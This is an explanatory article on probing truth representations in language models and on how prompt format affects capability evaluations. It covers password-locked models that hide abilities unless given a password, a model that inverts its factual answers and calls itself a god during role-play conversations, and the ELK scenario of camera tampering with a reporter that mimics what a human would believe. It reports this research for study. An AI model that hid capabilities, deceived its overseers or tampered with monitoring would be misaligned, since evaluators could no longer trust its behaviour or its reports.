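In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters the same statements in two formats. One was the bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe for each format at every layer, using the hidden state at the last token. They report the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B.

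For simple facts about cities, the truth directions for bare statements and questions were almost at right angles. A probe trained on either format could still separate true from false, so the question format mainly rotated the truth direction. On some tasks, it also made truth readable only at a later layer or lowered the best AUROC. When the researchers applied the bare-statement probes to the question format, AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers for simple facts and consistently for statements that required counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. Probes for arithmetic got worse but did not collapse.

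Whether the prompt included a question mattered much more than how the question was worded. Prompts that asked "TRUE or FALSE?" or whether the model could evaluate the statement produced truth directions close to the one for "Is the following correct?".

Poulis and colleagues then varied the layout to find out what caused the rotation. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the last token was not the cause. Removing only "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." still turned the direction away from the bare-statement one at most layers, though less than the real question did. The full effect therefore needed both the question and the cue to answer it.

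One explanation is that the probes detected different signals. At the end of a bare statement, the model is predicting whatever text might come next. After "Answer:", it is about to say whether the statement is true, so the hidden state there must encode that judgment in a form that later layers can turn into a word. The two signals would usually classify the same statements as true, but they would lie along different directions. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so this remains a guess.

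Some probes generalized better when the prompt asked whether a statement was true. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on bare two-step sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to simple facts. With the question in the prompt, its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The question may lead the model to represent sums and facts in a similar way. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes trained on counting.

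Rotation and loss can also occur together. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0 on such statements but only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on them, which recovered much of the drop but not all of it.

### Does a probe trained on statements work on questions?

Other researchers have found truth directions that still work after a larger change of format. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short-answer trivia questions, each with a proposed answer. The probes worked on both, and generally worked better when the prompt began with solved examples. They did almost as well when three of the five examples were wrong. On MMLU, the probes trained on simple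 statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

The probes were useful but made many mistakes. About 55% of the model's answers to the trivia questions were right. One probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. By these figures, about 20% of the answers it rejected were right.

Bao and colleagues also ran the control that Belinkov recommends, training probes on a version of the model with random parameters. Those probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the probes on the trained model, so the probes had not created the separation.

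These results are compatible with the rotation that Poulis and colleagues found. Bao and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of a proposed answer, where the text contains a complete claim, just as a bare statement does. Poulis and colleagues read it after "Answer:", before any answer appeared. When they removed that cue and ended the prompt with the statement, the direction barely changed.

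Researchers had already disagreed about why probes can fail to transfer to negated statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones and blamed the probing methods, whereas Bao and colleagues blame the models. In Bao and colleagues' tests, transfer to negated statements failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

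Poulis and colleagues found that the layer also matters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This would be expected if the probe only detected whether the city and country belong together, because true statements of the second kind name the wrong country. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

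### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem of transfer by training and testing new probes each time they altered a set of true and false statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered clauses so that sentences sounded like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four sets of statements and questions.

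Most of the new probes did worse than the originals, whereas they should have done as well if the alterations had only rotated the truth direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements, but this fell as the text became stranger. P(True), the model's own judgement of each statement, fell faster, even with six examples in the prompt.

Negation was an exception because it did not lower the AUROC of probes trained on negated statements, so the information was still in the model's activations. The failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found occurred when probes trained on other statements were applied to negated ones.

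To compare the alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each one after the text before it. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means that separation falls faster as the text becomes less probable. These are the slopes for a probe that can learn more complicated patterns than a single direction:

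| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA (school science) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

The slopes vary so much between models that the paper's general conclusion, that representations of truth are brittle, looks too broad. Gemma's slopes are close to zero, and the small positive ones on MMLU are within the margin of error. Its representations could be robust, or its probes could have performed too poorly at the start to get much worse. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for the second reason, since its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration. A simpler linear probe on Gemma-3-4B had a slope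 of 0.00 on all four sets, which would be surprising if it had worked well at the start.

Similarly, the steep slopes for Llama-3.1-70B do not establish that the largest model lost the most information, because each model computes its own perplexity. If a typo raises perplexity less in one model than in another, the same fall in AUROC gives a steeper slope.

Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their original wording. AUROC was higher on these questions but fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. The study does not report whether the model still answered correctly after the questions were altered, so it does not show the model getting an altered question right while its hidden states no longer separate true from false.

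### Does perplexity measure unfamiliarity?

Haller and colleagues interpret high perplexity as a sign that a statement looks unlike the model's training text. They checked this for OLMo, whose training data is public. They counted how often the six-token sequences in each statement appeared in that data and compared the average counts with perplexity across versions of the simple statements. The correlation was −0.69, so familiar text tended to have lower perplexity, but this relationship accounts for only about half of the variation. They reached the same conclusion about falling AUROC when they used the counts instead of perplexity.

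Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, a larger drop relative to perplexity than the other changes caused. Ordinary French is easy to predict for a model that has read a lot of French, even if it has not read a particular fact in French or represents that fact differently in the two languages. Perplexity also failed to predict which subjects were fragile. Some subjects with improbable text, such as electrical engineering, held up well, while high-school US history had more probable text and degraded sharply. Perplexity seems to work better for comparing a clean sentence with a misspelt copy than for measuring how well a model has learned a subject.

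The fall in AUROC could also come from the method rather than from lost knowledge. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones, so they may have missed information that became readable at a later layer. They also read only the last token. In "Paris is in France", the last word completes the claim, but in a reordered sentence the decisive word may come earlier.

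Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise reliance on the last token more generally. They also object to placing every statement on a single line from false to true, because a model may have no information either way, as with the invented names in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They built a probe that examines every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. Across 16 models, common probes did not reliably find a direction that transferred, and sometimes did worse than simply asking the model. A model might treat a badly misspelt city as an unknown one. The statement would then move towards "neither", but an ordinary probe would show only that true and false had become harder to separate.

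### When a conversation changes what counts as factual

Earlier conversation can change a model's truth representations even when the question stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each answer already filled in and trained a probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then measured how well the probe separated the two answers, summing over all the questions:

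margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

If the probe scores the factual answer at 2 and the false one at −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the representation has inverted.

The researchers began with a short conversation in which a user says it is opposite day and the model gives two deliberately false answers. The margin became negative even for unrelated science questions. This suggested that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore trained their later probes on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation, to find a direction that marked the factual answer in either case.

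Even this direction inverted during longer conversations, but only on questions about the topic under discussion. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. General science questions kept roughly their original margins, so neither flipping the probe's sign nor moving its cut-off would correct its readings on both kinds of question.

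The model's answers changed along with its hidden states. The table shows the percentage of factual answers. The researchers count "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
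| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |

This is therefore not a case of hidden knowledge. A probe would have agreed with the model's new answers and misled anyone using it to catch false statements.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the inversions to role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. The main conversations came from other models, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part. Similar changes appeared in a conversation that Gemma did take part in. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the sun changed almost nothing, and one about a conscious model with Gemma's name caused a modest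 shift.

The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one. However, the study covers few conversations because each needed its own set of questions. It also reads the hidden state after the answer is in the text, so it cannot show that the inverted representation caused the model's answers.

### Role-play without much change

Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that models can play a character without much change in how they represent truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), they had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether". They compared these with false statements on the same topics, which the character would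 have rejected.

In their first test, a probe trained on 1,600 bare statements also worked inside a chat template, the text that marks who is speaking. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen, compared with about 0.98 for a probe trained and tested in the same format. The template moved all the scores up or down together but did not rotate the truth direction, which matches the shift in the two-number example. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, however, the transferred probe did no better than chance.

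Instructions to play a character changed Llama's output but had little effect on its truth scores. Llama identified itself as the character every time, yet the character's false beliefs scored only slightly above the other false statements. Supplying up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life had an even smaller effect.

Some kinds of further training produced much larger changes than these prompts did, so an insensitive probe alone does not explain the prompts' small effect. The researchers scaled the scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The table shows how far training moved the relevant false statements towards true in Llama, and how often the model defended such statements when challenged.

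| Training | Change in truth score | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's speech | +0.05 | 14% |
| Training in the character's voice and worldview | +0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful examples that made the model broadly misaligned | +0.28 | 56% |

After training on examples of speech, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, and true statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs must have started at about 0.38, presumably because old scientific errors still sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure plausibility instead of truth.

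A truth direction can also rotate without false statements scoring as true. After the training in a character's worldview, the new direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original. After the harmful training, the similarity was higher, at 0.58, even though that training had moved false statements more than twice as far towards true.

### What could reconcile these findings?

Much of the disagreement about formats probably arises because researchers read the hidden state at different points in the prompt. Bao et al. and Sturgeon et al. read it at the end of a complete claim, and their probes transferred. Adding a chat template is a smaller change than it seems, because the statement still came last. Poulis et al. found that truth directions were nearly perpendicular when the prompt went on to request a verdict, and closely aligned when it did not.

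The result also depends on which layer researchers examine. If Sturgeon and colleagues had examined only layers 24 to 30 of Llama, they would have concluded that the truth direction is lost when a chat template is applied. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer for simple facts failed badly at some layers and not at others.

Position in the conversation is a less likely explanation for the disagreement about role-play. Lampinen and colleagues read the hidden state at the model's own answer. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, but moving them to the model's turn did not significantly change the results.

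The model's own earlier statements seem more important. The character prompts described a person's identity, era and manner of speaking, whereas in the conversations about consciousness and chakras the model made claims about the topic of the later questions. The weak effect of stories suggests that the claims have to appear as the model's own, rather than just as related content. The two studies also used different models and trained their probes on different material, one on questions with answers and the other on plain statements. Running both sets of prompts on one model would help settle the question.

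None of this fully explains the results of Haller and colleagues, because they retrained their probes. Their results are the best evidence here that changing surface form can make truth harder to read from a model, rather than only moving its representation. The evidence would be stronger if they had searched every layer and token again after each change.

### Where does the form of the answer take effect?

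The layer matters partly because the hidden state at the end of a question serves different purposes at successive layers. Wei, Fang and colleagues studied this in *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), using questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They separated the part of the hidden state that indicated which country the question was about from the part that indicated the continent. They then deleted or reversed each part at different layers and compared the effect on the answer with that of random changes of the same size.

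In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the country was readable from the first layer on every test question, but changing the country part of the hidden state measurably affected the answer only from layer 28. The continent emerged gradually, with the hidden state favouring the right one on 70% of questions at layer 21, 97% at layer 28 and 100% at layer 33. Deleting the continent part began to damage the answer at layer 27. A probe could therefore have read the country many layers before this test found any effect on the answer. This is an example of Belinkov's concern that information can be present in a model without necessarily being used.

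Changing one direction also gave weak control over the answer. At layer 32, reversing the country part made the model prefer the wrong continent on only 15 of 96 questions, and deleting it never did. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about another country changed the preferred answer on all 96.

Wei and colleagues then varied the required answer while keeping the fact the same. The model had to reply with a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an arbitrary code such as "dax", with a list in the prompt showing which code meant which continent. Using only questions with noun answers, they worked out what change to the hidden state would replace Africa with Asia, and applied it to the other two formats. The change shifted adjective answers towards the new continent in all three models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Across the three models,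 it worked for only one of the eleven sets of codes that a model could use without error.

The hidden states for natural answers therefore had something in common that those for codes mostly lacked. This may partly reflect similar wording, because the researchers made the change at or near each model's last layer, where the state may already be close to the model's next word, and "Africa" and "African" are nearly the same word. Earlier layers might share more between formats. The evidence also covers only one kind of fact in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

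The general order agrees with *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), which used simple calculations with months, days and clock times. Changing information about the input had more effect in earlier layers, and changing information about the output had more effect in later ones. The crossover came at a consistent depth across the three tasks. In the later layers, changing the direction of a hidden state altered the output, while changing only its length had almost no effect.

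If the answer format takes effect late in a model's computation, the model could compute the right content and still fail in one format. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts differed only in how they requested the answer. When the models chose between two labelled options, one for each direction of cause and effect, they were right almost every time. When they were asked a yes/no question about whether one thing caused the other, their accuracy fell sharply at every size, even though the direction of causation was still readable from their hidden states.

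## How should tests of what models can do allow for format?

A tester who asked the Qwen2.5 models only yes/no questions about cause and effect would have badly underestimated them, since they almost always chose correctly between two labelled options. A low score shows only that a model failed in the format tested. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the tester needs good reason to think that no other sensible format would have worked. A high score supports a stronger conclusion, because a model that succeeds in one format can do the task.

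High scores can also mislead, because the model may have guessed, seen the questions in training or found the answers online. A tester can check for each of these, but can't try every format that might raise a low score.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it receives. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it could not include a French-English dictionary.

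The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores on a given test and what it could score if better prompted, equipped or trained for the task. If a model scores 40% when given only the questions and 65% with a calculator and room to reason, the gap is at least 25 points. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible score, but it can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty.

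### Which score should a tester report?

The right summary depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a model scores 45%, 60%, 62%, 63% and 70% in five formats.

| Purpose | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a ceiling on a dangerous ability | Best format, plus a margin for formats not tried | Above 70% |
| Predicting reliability in ordinary use | Average over the formats people use | 60% |
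| Predicting reliability where errors are costly | Worst format that people use | 45% |

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on the score a model will achieve. The best format's score of 70% may be too low to serve as that bound, because different formats can succeed on different questions. The model might answer 85% of the questions correctly in at least one of the five formats. That figure is relevant if a malicious user can try several prompts and recognise a right answer, but much less relevant to someone who asks once and trusts the reply.

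A tester comparing models needs a rule for choosing prompts and should state it. One rule is to give every model the same prompt, which is fair if users will also do that. Another is to put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model. Without that requirement, a developer could try fifty prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's.

Nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, cooperate with the European Union on testing methods through a network called NAAIMES. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) requires the same scoring for every model but lets prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. For a dangerous ability, the worst case is the model's best performance, because that is when it could do the public the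 most harm.

### The cost of picking the best format

Reporting the best of many formats inflates the score, even if the formats are equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of 20 formats, and the tester uses 100 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring format will therefore score about 69% on average, 9 points above its true value by chance alone.

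Errors would be independent if each format had its own random set of questions. Testers normally use the same questions throughout, so an unusually hard set lowers all 20 scores together. This makes the errors correlated and leaves less room for one format to pull ahead by luck. If every pair of formats has a correlation of r, the average inflation is

1.87 × 4.9 × √(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.75, picking the best format adds 4.6 points, and that format averages about 65%. With a correlation of 1, all the formats get the same score, so picking the best adds nothing. That score could still be too high or too low, because the questions may be easier or harder than usual.

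Testers can remove the bias by choosing the format on one set of questions and scoring it on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. In the example, the chosen format would average 60% on the new questions. If one format really is better, the tester can still find it and get a fair estimate of its accuracy.

NAAIMES lists reusing the same questions for tuning and scoring among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the rest and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this split makes the final score imprecise. With 25 of the 100 questions left for scoring, the standard error is 9.8 points, about as large as the bias that the split removes. However, NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters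 more.

### Is it the question or the format?

Survey researchers randomly assign wordings to people, and testers can likewise randomly assign formats to questions. They can also ask a model every question in every format, which shows how much of the variation in its answers comes from the question and how much from the format. The table shows an invented example of how often a model was right when it answered four questions many times in each of two formats.

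| Question | Format A | Format B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| **Average** | **65%** | **55%** | **60%** |

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall 60%, and it splits into three parts:

- **Question:** The question averages are 30, 10, 10 and 30 points from 60%, which gives a variance of 500.
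- **Format:** Each format's average is 5 points from 60%, which gives 25.
- **Interaction:** Some questions suit one format better than the other. Question 2 averages 70% and format A adds 5 points, so we would expect 75%, but the model scored 90%. The average square of these leftovers is 125.

The total is 650, of which questions account for 77%, formats for 4% and the interaction for 19%. The small share for formats is easy to misread. If the tester asks n questions in each of f formats, the variance of the average score, ignoring random differences between runs, is

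500/n + 25/f + 125/(n × f)

Adding questions shrinks the terms that contain n but leaves the format term alone. If the variances in the small table held for a much larger set of questions and formats, four possible designs would compare as follows:

| Design | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one format | 100 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 questions, one format | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
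| 100 questions, each in five formats | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 100 questions, each randomly given one of five formats | 100 | 3.4 points |

Randomly assigning each question to one of five formats gives most of the benefit of asking every question in all five, without requiring extra answers. Asking ten times as many questions in one format hardly helps.

This makes sense only if the formats measure the same ability. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on models that grade language learners' replies, points out that a paraphrase is a different instrument if it adds a grading criterion. Getting the same result in repeated runs of one prompt also doesn't show that another prompt would give that result.

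### How much uncertainty comes from prompts in practice?

Messing (2026) applied this kind of analysis to MMLU in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, while prompt wording and its interactions accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

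The result was very different on a safety test where other models judged the answers. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 44% and disagreements between judges about particular answers contributed another 17%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

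Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's performance to changes in the prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MMLU result, mainly because they measured variation in individual answers, much of which cancels out in an average. They also used harsher changes, such as typos, and their figure includes random differences between runs. It also combines the format and interaction terms, which would make up 23% of the variance in the invented example. Their figure is more relevant to a user who asks one question than to someone comparing average scores, who should care more about Messing's.

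Two models, or two tests, can have the same average score but very different consistency on individual questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On problems about tables of penguins, the models tended to get each question either consistently right or consistently wrong. On problems about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less in difficulty.

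NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second estimate needs wider error bars because another set of questions might be easier or harder. Likewise, a claim about all reasonable prompts needs wider error bars than a claim about the one prompt tested.

### A statistical test for changes of wording

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows how easily wording can produce a false result. Helm and Priebe had ten models play shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would buy a product that a customer had described. To see how often standard tests raise a false alarm, they split 50 descriptions of wanting sneakers into two groups and compared the groups with each other.

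A test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time when none exists. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each product. With 50 shoppers, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of trials for nine of the models. The tenth model always said yes. The test treats the shoppers as independent, but a particular wording can push many of them in the same direction, so adding shoppers makes the false result look more certain.

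Helm and Priebe's alternative treats each wording as one piece of evidence:

1. For each pair of wordings, calculate the average difference between the two products across all shoppers.
2. Average these differences over the pairs.
3. Randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference and recalculate the average, many times over.
4. Count how often the recalculated average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

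Their test raised false alarms in 2% to 8% of trials with 50 shoppers. It needs at least six pairs of wordings to reach the 5% level. If five pairs all favour boots, only 2 of the 32 possible sign patterns are as extreme, so the exact p-value is 6%. With six pairs, it is 3%.

For the same total number of runs, using more wordings worked much better than repeating each wording more often. In a comparison of sneakers with boots, Mistral-3-14B showed a significant difference in every trial with 20 wordings and five repeats, but in only 49% of trials with five wordings and 20 repeats. A tester could similarly compare two models by taking the difference between their scores in each format. That would show whether one model's lead holds across formats, but the tester would still have to account for the choice of questions.

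### Can training reveal a hidden ability?

Testers can also look for hidden abilities by training a model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

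For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the locked ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because multiple-choice answers give the model so little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock the model's ability on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Poor examples worked less well, however many the researchers used. When they had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, rewarding the model for those answers usually worked, as long as the examples were not too bad.

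A 2025 follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, tested more techniques on models with password-protected abilities, including models locked in a new way. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, but editing its hidden states was ineffective.

These experiments may make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. The researchers had used training to hide the abilities, and more training might undo that more easily than it would close a gap that arose by itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes other ordinary ways fine-tuning can fail. For instance, a model might do a task best with a strategy no human would use, so training it to imitate people could limit its performance.

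### Revealing a skill or teaching it?

Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before fine-tuning, but when an ordinary model scores higher afterward, it may have either had the skill already or just learned it.

The number of examples helps to show whether training taught a model a skill or revealed one it already had. One program can't teach a model to code, so a big improvement after a single example almost certainly reveals an existing skill, though ten thousand programs might teach it a lot. Testers can also use problems that the examples don't answer. When Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia, it also did better on new questions, so the training had presumably improved its recall rather than supplied the answers. Testers can also give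 a weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, most of the skill may come from the examples.

For some risks, it hardly matters whether a model already had a skill or learned it during the test. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so a dangerous skill that takes a hundred examples to teach is nearly as worrying as one that is already there. If people can only send prompts to a model, a skill that it learned during the test is weaker evidence of what they could do with the model.

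### What do developers and evaluators do now?

A model's safety training can hide an ability from a test, because a refusal looks like a failure. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual refusal training. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic found that this version was still well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused to try, so testing only that model would not have measured its ability. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version for this test in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

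Developers' written commitments are much vaguer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. A policy that combined the best commitment on each point from all twelve would have scored 39%. These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they measure written commitments, so actual testing could be better or worse.

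Government evaluators have more specific guidance, but it is new. In early 2026, NIST was still seeking comments on a draft, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES tells evaluators to record every setting they try, including any they discard, and to check transcripts of failed attempts for refusals, misunderstood instructions and formatting errors. For knowledge tests, AISI prefers open-ended questions with answers of roughly 100 to 400 words, partly because multiple choice lets a model rule out wrong options.

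### What do academic papers leave out?

Most academic papers give too little detail for a reader to judge the elicitation gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. Of the papers whose full text they could read, 21.2% stated this.

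Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied to their model. About 72% described how they prompted it, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to them. The share of papers reporting every setting has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A paper might test a small model with reasoning switched off and conclude that "AI" can't diagnose patients. The audit didn't rerun any tests, so it doesn't show that such conclusions are wrong, but a reader of the abstract can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get the model's best performance.

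One illustration of how much settings could matter lowers a programming score from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning and tools. This probably overstates the effect of settings, because several steps also switch to an older model. In addition, six of the nine steps are estimated rather than measured.

### Can a test elicit too much?

Extensive elicitation takes money and expert time, and evaluators outside the big companies have little of either. NAAIMES leaves open which steps they should skip when they can't do them all. Messing's results suggest running a small pilot first to find out whether prompts, questions or judges cause most of the uncertainty, so that evaluators don't pay for twenty prompts when most of it comes from the judges.

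A score from weeks of tuning can also be a poor guide to the answers ordinary users will get. To find out whether a chatbot gives patients sound medical advice, testers should use the short, misspelt and incomplete questions that patients type, because an expert's prompt could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

The same objection applies to tests of dangerous abilities, because many criminals would not know how to fine-tune a model or build tools for it. AISI's answer is to match the elicitation to the skills, knowledge and resources of the people the test is about. A tester could report one score for a novice with a chat window and another for a well-funded team, and policymakers could then decide which threat concerns them.

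But the novice's score may soon rise, because one skilled person can find a prompt that works and post it online for novices to copy. AISI also suggests that results from heavy elicitation could help forecast what later models will do. If a model can do something dangerous only with a month of expert help today, its successor may do it when simply asked.

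## What does format dependence mean for eliciting latent knowledge?

Testers use an answer key to tell whether a new format helped. When nobody knows the right answer, changing the format may still change the model's answer, but testers can't tell which answer to believe.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes developers who train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras so they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the picture, but nobody can see it in the picture. What the model knows about the tampering would then be latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has and uses, or could use, but does not report.

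### Translating the model or imitating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. One approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions by reading the model's internal states. People ask it about situations they understand and reward answers that match their own.

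Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds what the model's internal states contain and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the same pictures would believe, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question "Has anyone tampered with the camera?":

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
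|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | No | No | Yes |
| Clumsy, visible tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perfectly disguised tampering | Yes | No | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people cannot provide correct labels, so adding more examples of the first two kinds would not distinguish the reporters. If people labelled disguised tampering as best they could, they would answer "no" and reward the simulator for a wrong answer.

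Changing the format doesn't solve this. If a reporter says "yes" in one format and "no" in another, at least one answer is wrong, so comparing formats can expose an unreliable reporter. But a person fooled by the picture would give the same wrong answer however a researcher worded the question, and so would a reporter that accurately simulates that person.

### Finding truth without labels

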